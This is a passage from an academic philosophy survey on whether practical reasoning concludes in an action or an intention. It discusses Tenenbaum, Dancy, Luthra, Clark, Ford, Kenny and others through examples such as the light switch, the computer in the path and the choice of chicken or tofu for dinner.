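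The two versions of the story may not be equally good counterexamples to the action view. Luthra (2013), in *Embodied Rational Agency*, opposes that view but doesn't accept forgetting as evidence against it, because he counts memory among the capacities that reasoning consists in. If the new books make the man forget his coffee, then on Luthra's account his capacity to reason has failed. The urgent friend is a better example, because the man may still remember the coffee while they talk.

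Even in the case of the friend, a defender of the action view can plausibly reply that the man was already getting a coffee when she stopped him. People can be doing something they never finish, which philosophers call the imperfective paradox. So if drawing a conclusion is starting to act, as Price thought, the man drew his conclusion when he set out, and the friend interrupted only his action. Tenenbaum couldn't give this reply in 2007, because he held that practical reasoning ends only when the action is completed.

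Paralysis is harder to handle this way. Luthra imagines someone who intends to go for a walk, not knowing that a dose of curare has paralysed her. She hasn't even begun to walk.

In his later book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum takes a broader view of what counts as acting. He now treats an intention for the future as an action with a gap at the beginning, as Paul (2023) explains in *Rational powers and inaction*. Someone who intends in winter to get in shape next summer is already pursuing that end, though she hasn't exercised yet. By the same standard, you might already be turning on the light when your arm fails. But Paul worries that if acting requires so little progress, the exercise of reason may remain largely in the mind, when Tenenbaum wanted it to extend to what people do.

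### Clark: the conclusion as what you intend

Clark (2001), in *The Action as Conclusion*, observes that this kind of objection is by far the most common reason for rejecting Aristotle's view, and argues that it fails. His reply depends on his milder version of the action view, on which the action is the conclusion because it is what you intend. Someone who concludes from a forecast that it will rain tomorrow has reached her conclusion even if tomorrow turns out dry. Likewise, if you conclude your reasoning by intending to flip the switch, that reasoning is complete even if your arm is paralysed and you never flip it.

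By "action", Clark means the sort of thing a person can do, such as keeping a secret or calling the doctor if a rash persists, rather than a particular event. He finds two problems with the proposal that what you intend is whatever particular action your intention leads to. It implies that if your intention led to nothing, you intended nothing. It also implies that if you intended yesterday to write to a friend and have now written the letter, we could learn more about what you intended yesterday by reading it, even though you hadn't yet decided on its details.

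Clark also anticipates the objection that "So I'll flip the switch" isn't a conclusion, because someone who says this is not concluding that anything is the case. He replies that the objection assumes that all arguments work by showing something to be true, which is just what the action view denies.

Clark escapes the objection, but, as Brunero worried, he uses "conclusion" for the act of believing in theoretical reasoning and for the content of an intention in practical reasoning. Clark could instead compare the two kinds of reasoning by what the reasoner concludes, a proposition in theoretical reasoning and a thing to do in practical reasoning. That comparison is consistent, but supporters of the intention view can agree with it. Paul, for example, already takes the content of the concluding intention to be a type of action.

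Tenenbaum goes further and doubts that the content of an intention is an action at all. He thinks you intend *that the light is turned on*, which is an effect of your action. He also points out that intentions are finely distinguished. If Mrs Jones is prowling around the house, you could intend to alert Mrs Jones without intending to alert a prowler, although by doing one you would do the other. Clark would therefore need a different action for every possible object of intention. This seems less damaging than Tenenbaum suggests, because alerting Mrs Jones and alerting a prowler are two things a person might set out to do, even if one flick of the switch would do both.

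### Trying to flip the switch

Another response is that you did do something, because you *tried* to turn on the light. Tenenbaum approaches this idea through a case in which you reason exactly as before, but your hand lands on the wrong switch and you set off the alarm. If your conclusion is what you did, you have reasoned from wanting to read to setting off an alarm, which would be stupid, when in fact you were only clumsy. You might say instead that your conclusion was just to flip a switch, but a clumsier person could miss the switches altogether. Everybody in these examples, though, seems to have at least tried to turn on the light.

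The problem is saying what trying consists of. If it involves moving your body, then paralysis can prevent trying too, and even a perfectly rational person might fail to try through bad luck. If it is a purely mental effort, which you can make whether or not your arm moves, then you did try, but your reasoning ended in something mental, which is much the same as the intention view.

Trying to get the light on also seems to be the wrong conclusion for your reasoning. Tenenbaum notes that a tennis player who wants to hit a good serve will wait for the wind to drop. If she wanted only to *try* to hit one, she could ignore the wind, because her attempt would be flawless however hard it blew. Paul similarly notes that staying out all night before a marathon is arguably compatible with trying to finish it, but a rational runner who is really trying will rule it out because it would keep her from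 finishing. In the same way, you were working out how to get the light on. If you had been working out only how to try, it would not have mattered whether the switch worked.

Tenenbaum nevertheless accepts a version of this response. In the clumsy case, he says, the conclusion is "this particular action of trying to turn the light on," where "trying" refers to the outward movement. This fits someone whose hand hits the alarm switch, because she was trying to turn on the light by moving her hand. But if your arm never moves, there is no outward movement for "trying" to refer to. Tenenbaum's treatment of Larry, who died before he could phone the restaurant, suggests that he would say you never reached an unconditional conclusion.

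### Does it matter that the arm is part of the body?

One argument that actions can't be conclusions of reasoning is that reasoning is mental and flipping a switch is bodily. In Luthra's careful version, a conclusion is part of the reasoning, and reasoning is a psychological process, which we don't carry out with our arms and legs. Walking consists at least partly in moving one's feet, so Luthra thinks it is not a psychological phenomenon.

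Schwenkler thinks this is a bad reason to reject the action view, because the serious doubts about reasoning to action apply equally to mental actions such as calculating a sum.

Luthra also considers mental actions, such as a woman's imagining herself on a beach after deciding to cope with a wave of anxiety that way. Her imagining is entirely mental, but he doesn't think it is the conclusion of her reasoning either. He holds that reasoning is figuring something out, and that practical reasoning is figuring out what to do. The woman had figured that out once she made up her mind to imagine the beach, though she still had to imagine it. Luthra compares the difference between making up one's mind and acting to the difference between making a promise and keeping it.

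This is a better reason to think your reasoning was complete when your arm failed, because you had settled what to do. A defender of the action view might object that Luthra has defined reasoning to suit himself, and that reasoning about what to do includes acting on one's thoughts. Luthra concedes that the disagreement may be partly about words. Both sides can accept that people have a capacity for practical thought and a larger capacity to act for reasons, which includes physical abilities.

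Luthra offers some independent evidence that reasoning is only the practical thought. Suppose a woman is loading an infirm man's groceries into his car when her elbow locks and everything spills onto the pavement. If she had no reason to expect trouble from her elbow, nobody would call her foolish or irrational. If she knew it might lock and went ahead anyway, they might, but they would be criticising her decision. Luthra thinks people are open to rational criticism only for psychological failures. If elbows were part of our capacity to reason, we would expect to be at fault at least sometimes when they failed.

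*On Not Getting Out of Bed* describes a case that seems to complicate this. You intend to get up right now, you haven't lost track of your intention, and nothing is wrong with your legs, but you stay in bed. A patient who isn't sure whether she is paralysed may also intend to move a leg and fail to move it, but only you are open to rational criticism. Your failure seems to come after you have formed the intention, so rationality must require more than forming it. Luthra would presumably reply that your intention wasn't strong enough, since he treats the strength of an intention as part of reasoning. Brunero doesn't need that reply, because he allows that failing to carry out an intention can be irrational without being a failure of *reasoning*.

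### Dancy: reasoning as responding to a situation

In *Practical Shape* (2018), Dancy rejects the picture of reasoning behind the objection. He thinks that when we reason, we try to find out which response the considerations before us, taken together, most favour, and to respond in that way. The response is a belief when we reason about what is the case, and an action when we reason about what to do. So on his view, practical reasoning includes acting as well as working out what to do.

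Dancy uses the term "practical shape" for the way the considerations in a situation combine. Some considerations favour a response, while others strengthen or weaken those that favour it, or determine whether they count at all. *Response to Schwenkler* (Dancy 2021) gives the example of grading an essay. Dancy decides for various reasons that the essay merits a B+, and he gives it that grade. He adds that he could have gone straight from those reasons to giving the grade, without first judging that the essay merited it.

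The theory also gives Dancy an answer to the complaint that an action can't follow from premises. He agrees that it can't, but he says the same of *believing*. The premises about Socrates entail a proposition, not anybody's act of believing it. If people can still respond to considerations by believing something, it isn't obvious why they can't respond by acting.

In a review of *Practical Shape*, Hyman (2019) writes that Dancy's account has "an inference-shaped hole in the middle." He imagines a doctor who knows that her patient has an infection that needs treatment, that antibiotics would be suitable, and that penicillin is an antibiotic. She prescribes penicillin, which is the response these facts most favour. But Dancy doesn't explain how she gets from the facts to the prescription. The natural explanation is that she infers that penicillin is a suitable treatment, or that the patient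 shall be given it, and then writes the prescription. If that is right, she could have made the whole inference even if her hand had been paralysed before she picked up a pen.

Way raises a different worry in *Review of Practical Shape*. Feeling grateful or angry can also be a direct and fitting response to a complicated situation, so Dancy's theory seems to imply that we could reason our way to gratitude. Way doesn't rule this out, but he is surprised that it should be so easy to establish.

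### Focalism and the incomplete house

Dancy still has to address cases where people's reasoning never reaches action. Robert Audi had raised this difficulty along with two others, and Monti (2019) quotes all three in a review of *Practical Shape*. According to Audi, the action view combines reasoning with action based on it, doesn't adequately explain how the reasoning concludes, and can't accommodate cases in which the action doesn't occur.

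Dancy's answer to the last of these relies on a method he calls focalism. He picks out certain central cases of practical reasoning and explains other cases by their resemblance to them, rather than looking for conditions that every case must meet. The central cases end in action. When forgetfulness, distraction or paralysis prevents the action, the reasoning is incomplete. Dancy writes that "An incomplete house is still a house," and he counts such reasoning as practical because it is similar enough to the central cases.

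The objection was that your reasoning is *complete*, but this reply only answers the charge that the action view can't count your thinking as reasoning at all. Dancy also says that a car without a wheel is still a car. Monti answers that your reasoning is more like a car that has all its parts but for some reason can't be driven the way you expected.

Brunero agrees that something went wrong when your arm failed, but he thinks it was the execution of your intention. He suspects that Dancy's central cases already contain something besides reasoning, as Audi had said. His analogy is a man who has promised to help his wife once the football game is over. He is still watching the post-game show, and he insists that the game hasn't ended. When she points out that some games have no post-game show, he replies that those are imperfect games, but close enough to his central examples to count. She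 would say that he has chosen the wrong central examples. (Brunero calls the analogy silly and means it only to show where the two sides disagree.)

Brunero's other criticism is that focalism makes it hard to distinguish reasoning from merely acting for a reason. Dancy wants to keep the two apart. He gets off the bus because it is his stop, but he does so out of habit, without reasoning. He thinks reasoning differs in responding to something more complex. Brunero replies with a more complex bus ride, in which one stop is very close to the office and another offers a more pleasant walk, though the pleasantness counts for less in bad weather. On a rainy day, a regular passenger may get off at the closer stop without stopping to think. He has responded correctly to a fairly complex situation, but he still doesn't seem to have reasoned.

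Focalism makes this worse, according to Brunero. Suppose Dancy counts the complex bus ride as reasoning. The simple one differs from it only slightly, so it should also count by resemblance, but Dancy says it isn't reasoning. If a case can lack the action and still count, it is unclear why a slightly less complex case can't. Dancy leaves us to judge which similarities matter, and Way doubts that Dancy's theory gives us much to go on. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy is reasoning, though her considerations may not support her conclusion at all. Someone who reaches a well-supported belief by wishful thinking isn't reasoning, but she is closer to Dancy's ideal when measured by how well the response fits the situation.

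The bus example is not a problem for every defender of the action view. For Anscombe, the pumping man's action can have the structure of a practical syllogism even if he didn't think through his plan, and Small would probably say the same of a passenger who gets off in order to reach the office. Brunero considers a passenger like this but thinks that someone who acts purely from habit isn't acting in light of reasoning.

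Dancy has a better answer to the charge that his central cases are hybrids. Way notes that Dancy's approach resembles disjunctivism in the philosophy of perception. Disjunctivists deny that seeing a cat consists of an experience you could also have while hallucinating, plus a real cat. They explain hallucination by its relation to seeing. Dancy could similarly reject the last step of the objection, that someone whose arm works grades the essay by doing the same complete reasoning as you and also moving the pen.

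This is a coherent position, but it needs a reason to treat the successful case as basic. Dancy's reason is his theory that reasoning is responding. Someone who agrees with Luthra that reasoning is figuring out what to do will start instead from the point at which you had made up your mind. A defender of the action view would have to find something you still needed to work out when your arm failed to show that you hadn't finished reasoning in Luthra's sense.

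## The computer in front of the light switch: general intentions and particular actions

Tenenbaum thinks you did have something left to work out. When you form the intention to turn on the light, you haven't settled which way to walk to the switch, how to reach for it, or what to do if something is in your way. In his 2007 paper, he argues that practical reasoning has to cover details like these, because any of them could make a sensible action foolish. If he is right, the intention view is wrong even about people whose arms work.

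In his main example, you want to read in the bedroom, so you have to turn on the light. Your computer is in the straight path to the switch. You could easily shove it aside, but you know this would damage it, and you would much rather keep the computer than read. If you take the straight path anyway, you do exactly what you intended, yet you are irrational, and the problem is to say where you went wrong.

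### Two constraints on good reasoning

Tenenbaum distinguishes two kinds of premise. Some state what the reasoner believes, and these are sound if they are true. Others state her ends, and these are sound if the ends are ones she should have. He then adopts two constraints, of which the first is the minimum requirement on valid reasoning that we met earlier:

- **C1.** If the premises are sound, valid reasoning from them never ends in a conclusion that no fully rational person in that situation could accept.
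- **C2.** If someone acts irrationally, then she has irrationally formed a belief or an end without inferring it from anything, or she has reasoned invalidly, or some other irrational process has taken place in her.

C2 excludes irrationality that isn't due to any specific failure. Tenenbaum doesn't argue for C2, but he thinks it would be surprising if the intention view depended on denying it. He includes the last item on the list in case he has overlooked some kind of failure, and says his argument doesn't rely on the list being complete without it.

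You might reason, "I want to read in the bedroom; to do that I must turn on the light; so I intend to turn on the light." But if you also know that the children are asleep, that the light would wake them, and that you care more about their sleep than about your book, you would be intending to act against your own preferences, even though the premises are still sound. By C1, the reasoning is therefore valid only with the qualification "if everything else is equal", and Tenenbaum has already argued that practical reasoning cannot end in a conditional conclusion.

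We can try to fix this by adding a premise that everything else *is* equal, or by listing every consideration that bears on whether to turn on the light. Suppose we do, and there are no sleeping children. You now intend, without qualification, to turn on the light, and you walk into the computer. Tenenbaum sees nothing wrong with your beliefs or ends, and no unusual mental process to blame. By C2, the fault must lie in your reasoning.

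### The dilemma

He thinks the trouble arises because intentions are general and actions are particular. Many different actions would count as carrying out your intention to turn on the light, but the one you perform is a single event, with a definite route, speed, grip and effect on the objects around you. So a defender of the intention view has two options. She can say that your reasoning justifies every way of carrying out the intention, which is false, because one way is to go through the computer. Or she can say that it justifies only some ways, but then you still have to work out which ones, so your reasoning isn't over.

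Tenenbaum supports this with the principle from the toxin case, that an intention is normally justified only if carrying it out is. The principle is plausible if it means that some way of carrying out the intention must be justified, but much less plausible if it means that every way must be. You can be justified in intending to go to Paris even though you could get there in a stolen car. Tenenbaum expects this reply and says that it merely takes the second option. His argument therefore depends on whether choosing how to carry out an intention belongs to the same piece of reasoning as forming it.

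### Three repairs

One repair is to make the intention more detailed. Since you knew about the computer, perhaps you intended from the start to walk around it and then turn on the light. But you could still fulfill that intention by flipping the switch with your mouth, which would taste bad and expose you to germs. To rule out every such action, you would have to represent the layout of the room, every obstacle and the movements of your arms and legs, and it is hard to believe that anyone does this before turning on a light. Even that wouldn't be enough, because you can learn things as you walk. For example, there might be shards of glass on the floor that you couldn't see from where you formed the intention.

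Another repair covers all the surprises at once. You intend to turn on the light while making sure that, as far as you can tell, no foreseeable effect of how you do it outweighs the value of doing it. Tenenbaum replies that this intention has the form "I'll do it unless..." or "I'll do it in some way", and you still have to find the right way.

Davidson's account of intention suggests a different repair, which Tenenbaum doesn't discuss. Just as someone who intends to eat a sweet needn't add "unless it is poisoned", you might judge it desirable to turn on the light while taking it for granted that you will walk around the computer. This explains how you can allow for the computer, which you know about, but not for the glass. Once you see the glass, though, you have learned something new, and it is natural to say that you then start to reason again.

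Tenenbaum thinks a similar idea is his opponents' best option. They could say that you form a new intention at every point where you have a choice, such as to take this step, to move your hand towards the switch, or to press it. You can't change what you are doing between these points, so nothing you learn then can make you irrational. He doesn't object to how many intentions this requires, or to your being unaware of most of them.

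He first objects that these intentions would hardly be separable from what you are doing. They would be intentions in action, and he thinks relying on them comes close to accepting the action view. His second objection is that many activities don't divide into steps. A runner can decide to stop at any moment, and her failure to do so could always be a failure of deliberation, so there is no obvious place where one intention ends and the next begins. He also rejects the compromise that reasoning sometimes ends in an intention and sometimes in an action, because most actions take time and some skill, which would leave very few cases for the intention view.

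### Two tennis players

Tenenbaum's remaining objection concerns skill. Two people, one skilled and one a beginner, are playing tennis. Unusually, the beginner works out each shot by explicit reasoning and still has time to hit the ball. Each player sees that the opponent has left one side of the court open and decides to hit a hard shot there.

After deciding on a shot, the beginner still has to estimate the speed and path of the ball, and then decide how to angle his racket and how hard to swing. If he has all the relevant information and still chooses the wrong angle, he has deliberated badly. The skilled player just hits the ball. If someone asked her why she had tilted her racket down so sharply, she might not realise that she had. When she misses, she has played a bad shot, but she hasn't been irrational. So she seems to have formed no further intentions after deciding on the shot.

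But now suppose that children keep running across the court. Someone asks her how she could hit the ball so hard when a child might have run into its path after she had decided on the shot. She may reasonably answer that she would have seen any such child before her racket met the ball, and would have aimed elsewhere. Tenenbaum thinks we need this answer to judge whether her reasoning was acceptable, which suggests she could still conclude, just before she hit the ball, that she could go ahead. If every conclusion is an intention, she must have formed a further intention after all.

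The proposal that each choice has its own intention therefore implies that the skilled player both has and lacks further intentions. Tenenbaum's own explanation is that a skilled person controls how she carries out an intention, and can still revise it, without representing how she is carrying it out.

This seems right about skill, and it counts against the view that people control their actions only by forming intentions. It is less clear that it counts against the intention view. Bratman's work suggests another description of the player, on which she has a single intention, to hit a hard shot to the open side, and is disposed to reconsider it if a child appears. Such a disposition can be part of being a reasonable person without being a further conclusion. And Tenenbaum says that she didn't deliberate, well or badly, about the angle of her racket. But the angle is a feature of the particular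 action she performed, so her reasoning did not determine every feature of that action.

### What reasoning justifies, according to Tenenbaum

Tenenbaum concludes that reasoning justifies the action itself. He would write the conclusion of your reasoning as "This particular action of turning the light on," which needs no clause about other things being equal. The inference was valid if you walked around the computer and nothing else made your action unwarranted, but invalid if you walked through the computer.

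Tenenbaum thinks theoretical reasoning does not face the same problem, because it aims at knowledge or true belief, while practical reasoning aims at justified action. Any rain tomorrow will have a particular intensity and duration, but a forecaster can conclude simply that it will rain. If it is true that it will rain heavily, it is also true that it will rain, so the forecaster's conclusion needs no more detail. But you can be justified in eating without being justified in eating heavily. An opponent could accept all of this except the claim about the aim of practical reasoning. If that aim is to figure out what to do, as Luthra thinks, then you had achieved it before you moved, even though you could still act badly afterwards.

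Tenenbaum's view also has an odd consequence. Suppose that on both Monday and Tuesday you want to read and believe that you need the light on. On Monday you walk around the computer, and on Tuesday you go through it. Your premises were the same on both days, but your reasoning was valid only on Monday. Tenenbaum accepts that the validity of an inference to one action doesn't depend on whether the same premises would justify another action of the same type. He infers that the validity of a practical inference doesn't come from its form, and that adding a premise can spoil a good inference, as when you learn that the switch will electrocute you. Many philosophers think the same about ordinary inferences from evidence. But here, unusually, the conclusion is better on one day than on the other because of something that isn't in the premises.

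This account gives Tenenbaum a reply to an old objection to the action view, which he illustrates with an example of Davidson's. A woman flips a switch, thereby turning on the light and alerting a prowler she doesn't know is there. On Davidson's account, these are three descriptions of one action. If her reasoning ended in that action, it seems that we should be able to describe it in a way that sounds like a terrible inference: she wanted to read, she believed that she needed the light on, *and so* she alerted a prowler.

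Tenenbaum says that the inference is good. The reasoning justified her action, and that action was also her alerting the prowler, so a fully rational person could have done it, although not with that description in mind. Describing the action as turning on the light only makes the inference's validity easier to see. He compares this to theoretical arguments, where replacing a proposition with an equivalent one can turn an obviously valid argument into one that only a skilled logician could recognise as valid.

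The comparison is not very close. Given enough time, the logician can derive the rewritten conclusion from the original premises, but nobody could reason from wanting to read to alerting a prowler without learning that there was a prowler. Anscombe's version of the action view avoids this difficulty, because the premises show a point in turning on the light but none in alerting anybody.

Tenenbaum's reasoning about the prowler also applies to the clumsy person who reaches for the light switch and sets off the alarm. He takes her conclusion to be her particular action of trying to turn on the light. But the same action set off the alarm, so "this particular action of setting off the alarm" should describe her conclusion just as well. He can accept this and say that it sounds stupid only because the description hides what she was trying to do.

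Paul thinks that what someone intends can make a difference that the type of action she performs doesn't capture. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*, she imagines three people who each reason their way to bombing an enemy target. One doesn't foresee that civilians will die, another foresees their deaths as an unwelcome side effect, and the third sees them as part of the goal. All three have concluded that they should bomb the target, but the content of what they have done differs, so she argues that an attitude, rather than the action, carries this content.

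Tenenbaum could reply that the three differ in their premises. The first lacks a belief that the second has, and the third has an additional end. He also allows that foreseen but unintended effects can matter to whether a person's reasoning was sound. This seems to answer Paul's case adequately, but the answer is easier to give if the reasoner's ends and beliefs determine which descriptions of the action matter, which is a step towards Anscombe's view.

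### Was the walk to the switch part of the reasoning?

Paul's own view suggests a more direct reply to the computer example. In the interview, she says that the two sides really disagree about how to explain and rationalise action, especially about whether the most basic explanation involves the agent's psychological and executive capacities. A person uses her executive capacities to carry out her intentions. If these are distinct from her ability to reason, she can use them badly after reasoning well, so careless execution could be irrational without being bad reasoning.

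To see whether this works, we need to know more about the person who broke the computer. Perhaps she was absent-minded. She knew the computer was there and would have said so if anyone had asked, but she was thinking about her book and walked straight ahead. In that case it is natural to say that her decision was fine but she then failed to pay attention. C2 doesn't exclude this, because its last item allows for irrational processes other than reasoning. Tenenbaum says that no *unusual* process could be to blame, but failing to use what you know is not unusual.

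She may instead have seen the computer, realised that she was about to break it, and kept going. This is a more serious failure, but it seems to be a new, bad decision. She could have reasoned well when she decided to turn on the light and badly, or not at all, when she decided to keep walking. Similarly, someone who accepts a ridiculously low offer for her house may still have been right to decide to sell it.

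Tenenbaum would say that both explanations divide one exercise of reason into two. In *Minimalism about Intention*, he observes that philosophers now tend to state the principles of practical rationality in terms of intentions, because intentions seem to be under our rational control in a way that actions are not. He wants to give the main role back to actions, an aim he also pursues in his later book. The skilled tennis player is good evidence that people rationally control what they are doing while they do it. But an executive capacity can also be responsive to reasons, so this evidence doesn't show that all such control is *reasoning*.

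Separating execution from reasoning does create a problem, which Samuel Asarnow describes in *On Not Getting Out of Bed*. Suppose you intend to get up but lazily stay in bed. If practical reasoning ends in action, your failure is simply a failure of reason. People who think, as Broome does, that rationality depends only on a person's mind have more trouble explaining the failure, because your beliefs and intentions seem to be in order. Asarnow considers six explanations they might give and finds none of them obviously attractive.

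Broome avoids the problem by denying that the case is possible. He holds that an intention to do something is a disposition to do it, so if nothing prevented you from getting up and you still didn't, you never intended to. Asarnow doubts this, partly because he seems to remember many times when he intended to get up and didn't, though nothing prevented him. But even if Broome is right, his argument doesn't apply to the computer case, because that person did turn on the light. Her case is also easier for Broome because her preferences and beliefs together called for her to intend to go around the computer, but she didn't, so there was something wrong with her mind as well as her route.

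### Do reasons favour particular actions?

A further objection comes from Dancy, who also holds the action view. He agrees with Tenenbaum that people can reason to an action, but not that their reasons single out a particular one. In the passages Schwenkler quotes from *Practical Shape*, Dancy writes that the considerations in someone's deliberation favour "responding in that way", and that when she deliberates well, she acts in the *sort* of way that they most favour. Paul similarly holds that such considerations nearly always support only a type of action. The reasons for signing a contract, for example, don't favour one pen over another.

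The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard made a related point in 1932, arguing that being something one ought to do cannot be a property of an action. You can have an obligation that you never fulfil, and then there is no action to have the property. That you ought to act in a certain way is a fact about you. We can say the same about reasons. If you stay in your chair all evening, you still had a good reason to turn on the light, but it was not a reason for a particular act of turning it on, because no such act took place. Nor is there such an act yet while you are deliberating.

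This is awkward for Tenenbaum's claim that reasoning justifies a particular action and not an intention to perform an action of some type. But it doesn't follow that the action can't complete the reasoning, since a belief reached by inference doesn't exist before it is inferred either. In *Reasoning's relation to bodily action*, Jenkins distinguishes Dancy's question of how an action is related to the considerations in favour of it from the question of whether performing a bodily action can *be* completing a piece of reasoning. Even if considerations only ever favour an action of some type, you could still complete your reasoning by performing one.

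Small distinguishes what people do from their doing it. Eating an apple is something you and I have both done, and might do again tomorrow, but your eating and mine are separate events. The same is true of believing and intending: two people can intend the same thing, although each has her own intention. So when Tenenbaum contrasts general intentions with particular actions, he is comparing *what* someone intends with her *doing* something. If we compare like with like, the intending and the doing are both particular, and what she intends and what she does are both general.

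I don't think this removes his problem altogether, because your turning on the light has further features that could break a computer, which your intending to turn it on lacks. Someone who evaluates what you did has to consider those features. But it doesn't follow that your reasoning has to settle them, and the example of the skilled player's racket suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

### The bomb with the unknown wire

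The best support for Tenenbaum may come from cases in which someone clearly can't act on a general conclusion. In Anton Ford's bomb example, you can't tell which wire leads to the detonator. You might still intend to cut the wire that does, but you wouldn't have finished working out what to do, because you wouldn't know which wire to cut.

In *On What Is in Front of Your Nose*, Ford (2016) argues that most modern accounts of practical reasoning leave out the agent's perception of particulars, the actual people and things in front of her. These accounts treat the second premise of a practical syllogism as a belief about means and ends, such as that cutting the wire will disarm the bomb, and he finds this among followers of both Anscombe and Davidson. On his reading, Aristotle thought that this premise concerned particulars, which the agent knows about through perception. Ford argues that without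 such perception, practical reasoning could never reach a conclusion.

This is a strong case against the view that reasoning about what to do is always complete once the reasoner has formed a general intention. But it shows that your conclusion has to be about a particular wire, not that it has to be a particular action. Suppose you trace the wires, find that the blue one in front of you leads to the detonator, and now intend to cut *this* wire. Your intention is still general in Tenenbaum's sense, because you could carry it out with either hand, quickly or slowly. If none of these differences affects the bomb, nobody would say that you still don't know what to do. If one of them does, say because a sudden jolt would set it off, you need to think about that before you cut.

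## Chicken, tofu or sausage: reasoning to one of several good options

In most everyday choices, more than one option would do, unlike when you are disarming a bomb and have to find the one right wire before you cut. Schwenkler describes a parent who has to make dinner and finds tofu, chicken and sausage in the fridge. The children are clamouring for sausage, but the family had it two nights ago. Chicken is healthy but messy to cook. Tofu is cheap and easy, but nobody likes it much. The parent thinks for a moment and starts on the chicken.

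She is making chicken because it is healthy and the family needs dinner, so she seems to have reasoned her way to it. But she need not believe that the case for chicken was stronger than the case for the other two, and her reasons for making tofu may have been just as good. If premises have to single out their conclusion, then neither making chicken nor deciding to make it is a conclusion. The example is thus a problem for the intention view as well as the action view.

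Schwenkler compares the cook with a detective. Three suspects each had a motive and the means, and none has a very good alibi. The detective can't reasonably conclude that the butler did it. She can believe that he might have done it, or that he did it unless the gardener framed him, and she can even bet on it, but she has to suspend judgement about who did it. Schwenkler thinks the same holds even if the evidence against the butler is somewhat stronger than the evidence against the others. By contrast, someone who isn't sure which of two routes to work is faster can simply take the one that looks more promising.

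The difference is in what the reasons rule out. Evidence that shows the butler was the culprit also clears the gardener, but the cook's reasons for making chicken don't show that anything was wrong with sausage.

### Means that are enough but not necessary

Ordinary logic can deal with some practical reasoning. Suppose the cook wants roast chicken, and there will be roast chicken only if she turns on the oven. The step to turning on the oven follows the pattern called modus ponens, which takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Small contrasts this with reasoning to a means that is merely sufficient:

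| | Necessary means | Sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | p (there is roast chicken) | p (there is dinner) |
| Premise | If p, then q | If r, then p |
| Conclusion | q (I turn on the oven) | r (I cook chicken) |

The third line of the right-hand column doesn't follow from the first two by any rule of propositional logic. In theoretical reasoning, the step would be a fallacy. For example, "The butler did it" doesn't follow from "If the butler did it, the silver will be missing" and "The silver is missing."

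Yet people take means that are sufficient but not necessary all the time. In a passage that Small quotes, Anscombe calls a choice among several suitable alternatives "by far the most common situation for anyone pursuing an objective." If only steps to necessary means were valid, much sensible behaviour would be irrational or unrelated to reasoning.

Sufficient means also seem more basic than necessary ones, as the example of the driver with the stuck garage door showed. Brown (2024) argues in *The Use of Reason* that a necessary step is worth taking only if you have, or hope to find, a plan sufficient to reach your end.

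### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

In 1966 Anthony Kenny proposed a separate logic for practical reasoning. The rules of theoretical reasoning are meant to stop us moving from truths to falsehoods. Kenny thought practical rules should stop us moving from a plan that would satisfy our desires to one that wouldn't. He called the contents of such plans "fiats". They specify how things are to be, and are written with an exclamation mark to distinguish them from statements of fact.

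Kenny's main rule reverses ordinary logic. If A entails B, you may move from the fiat B! to the fiat A!. For example, "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so you may move from "I hug someone!" to "I hug Fred!". You can also use facts as premises, as in Small's version of the Vitamin X example:

1. I get some Vitamin X in me! (objective)
2. This contains Vitamin X. (belief)
3. So, I eat some of this! (conclusion)

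The inference is valid in Kenny's logic because "I eat some of this" and "This contains Vitamin X" together entail "I get some Vitamin X in me." The cook can reason in the same way from "There is dinner!" to "I cook chicken!". She could also reason to "I cook tofu!", so a reasoner doesn't have to make an inference just because it is valid in this logic.

Small reports three objections that Anscombe made to this logic. One is that it "comically excludes" inferences to means that are necessary but not sufficient. Turning on the oven doesn't entail that there will be roast chicken, since the oven may be empty. So the cook can't use Kenny's rule to get from wanting roast chicken to turning on the oven, which is the one step that was easy to derive in ordinary logic.

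The logic also allows too many inferences. "I cook chicken and repaint the kitchen" entails "I cook chicken", so it lets the cook move from the fiat "I cook chicken!" to the fiat "I cook chicken and repaint the kitchen!", or to one with any other addition. Carrying out the longer plan would get the chicken cooked, but it is absurd to say that the plan follows from wanting chicken.

Small thinks Anscombe's deepest objection is that Kenny's logic is superfluous. Each of its inferences is an ordinary inference run backwards, so we need only ordinary logic and two ways of using it. Small compares Kenny to someone who claims that the road from Thebes to Athens is a different road from the one from Athens to Thebes. (This is the thought behind Anscombe's gardener and forecaster, who use the same premises for different purposes.)

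Kenny later accepted a criticism Anscombe had made, according to *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004). He wrote that his logic dealt only with which states of affairs would satisfy a want, and that it would be "useful only to fairy godmothers" without a further logic for describing actions.

Small makes a related criticism of Anscombe's own account, which Brown takes up. A sufficient condition isn't always a means. Running quickly is sufficient for running, for example, but it isn't a means of running. So Brown thinks the premise should mention means explicitly. Someone who wants breakfast can reason that cooking eggs is one way to make it, and so decide to cook some. This form doesn't license repainting the kitchen, because repainting it isn't part of any way to cook chicken. But yogurt would fit the form just as well. If Brown is right, a practical inference can be good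 even though an equally good one leads to a different conclusion.

### Is the chosen means always the best?

One could avoid this result by supposing that the cook must have had some reason to choose chicken over tofu and sausage, such as that it was healthier. In that case, she really wanted the healthiest dinner she could make, and chicken was *necessary* for that, so modus ponens would apply after all.

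Small rejects this proposal. Someone can intentionally make chicken without intentionally making it *rather than tofu*, and even if she does the latter, she may have no particular reason for choosing chicken over tofu. Even if she chose chicken because it was healthier, she need not have been aiming at the healthiest possible dinner. She could have made sausage without giving up any aim she had. At most, her choice gave her a more specific aim than she started with.

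Small also thinks the proposal may be empty, because the only evidence that she thought chicken was best may be that she made it. He suspects that some philosophers have mistaken a "middle-class pathology" for a principle of practical reasoning. He has in mind people who can't make a modest purchase without agonising over consumer reports, and admits that he is one of them.

Broome's theory contains a more careful version of the idea. As Brown explains it, if you believe that you must take one of several means to reach your end, rationality requires you to intend to take one or another of them. A separate requirement is to choose the one you believe is best. Broome acknowledges that he doesn't know how to state this second requirement accurately.

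Brown objects that people rarely have such a list of alternatives in mind. Someone may make eggs for breakfast because they are the first thing she thinks of, without considering oatmeal, and her reasoning need not be faulty. If we shortened the list to "eggs or some other means" and her reasoning ended there, she would have concluded little more than that she was going to make breakfast somehow. In any case, a requirement to choose the best means doesn't help when two of them are equally good.

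### Plumping for a pen

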